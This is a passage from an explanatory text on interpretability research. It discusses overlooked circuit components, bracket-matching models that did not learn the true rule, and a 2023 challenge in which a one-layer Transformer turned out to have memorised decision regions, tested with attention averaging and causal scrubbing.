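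The opposite mistake is to stop looking after finding the familiar parts of a circuit. In a five-layer Transformer trained on a two-step version of induction, Musat and colleagues found the four components of a standard induction circuit and three others that the standard circuit doesn't include. On their own, the seven components had an accuracy of 92.2%, which fell to 59.4% without the three extra ones. Someone who looked only for familiar attention patterns would have found a real circuit but missed components that much of its accuracy depended on.

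### A rule the model never learned

A model trained on a symbolic task may learn something other than the task's rule that gives mostly the same answers, and people who know the rule can mistakenly read it into the model. The bracket models, for example, did well on strings of the length they had seen in training but much less well on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, so they had not learned a general way to match brackets. Wen and colleagues found that models further from cancelling their matched pairs were less accurate on long strings. Training the models to ignore extra matched pairs improved both the cancellation and the accuracy.

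A public interpretability challenge from 2023 is a more extreme case. It supplied a trained one-layer Transformer with eight heads and asked people to find the rule behind its training labels and how the model worked. Each input was two numbers from 0 to 112 and a constant third token, and the answer was 0 or 1. The model was right for 98.6% of the 12,769 possible inputs. The format is almost the same as in the addition task modulo 113, where a one-layer model had learned to use sines and cosines.

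Two researchers looked for a pattern in the attention maps and found none. They then fixed each head's map to its average over all inputs, and the model was still right 92.7% of the time. With fixed attention, the vector at the last position after the attention layer is a constant plus one vector for each number. Two directions in this vector were enough to predict most of the answers. In effect, the model answers 1 if

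u(a) + v(b) > s and u′(a) + v′(b) > t

where a and b are the two numbers, s and t are thresholds, and u, v, u′ and v′ are lists with one learned value per number. The MLP combines the two conditions. This description matched 97.9% of the answers of the fixed-attention model and 91.5% of those of the original.

The researchers tested the account with causal scrubbing, swapping activations wherever the two conditions allowed it. The original model was still right for 94.1% of inputs. They concluded that the model had memorised, in compressed form, the regions where the answer is 1 and filled in the gaps between its training examples. If so, nobody could recover the original rule from the weights, because they never contained it.

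The test supports the researchers' account of the MLP better than their decision to ignore attention. Holding the attention maps fixed raised the error rate from 1.4% to 7.3%, so the varying weights affect hundreds of answers. The researchers suspected this variation is noise that the rest of the model has learned to correct for. They predicted that the fixed-attention model would go wrong mainly on inputs close to one of the thresholds, and it did, though they did not consider this conclusive.

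The lack of a visible formula also doesn't prove that the model has none, because the four lists could follow a formula that nobody recognised. The errors fit the idea of memorised regions better, since they cluster where the boundary between the two answers is curved. The challenge's author accepted the solution but considered the missing rule a real limitation, because understanding such a model may teach people little about the subject it was trained on. He also noted that the solution doesn't explain why the model had trouble with the curved boundaries when it had learned a set of irregularly spaced bars so well.
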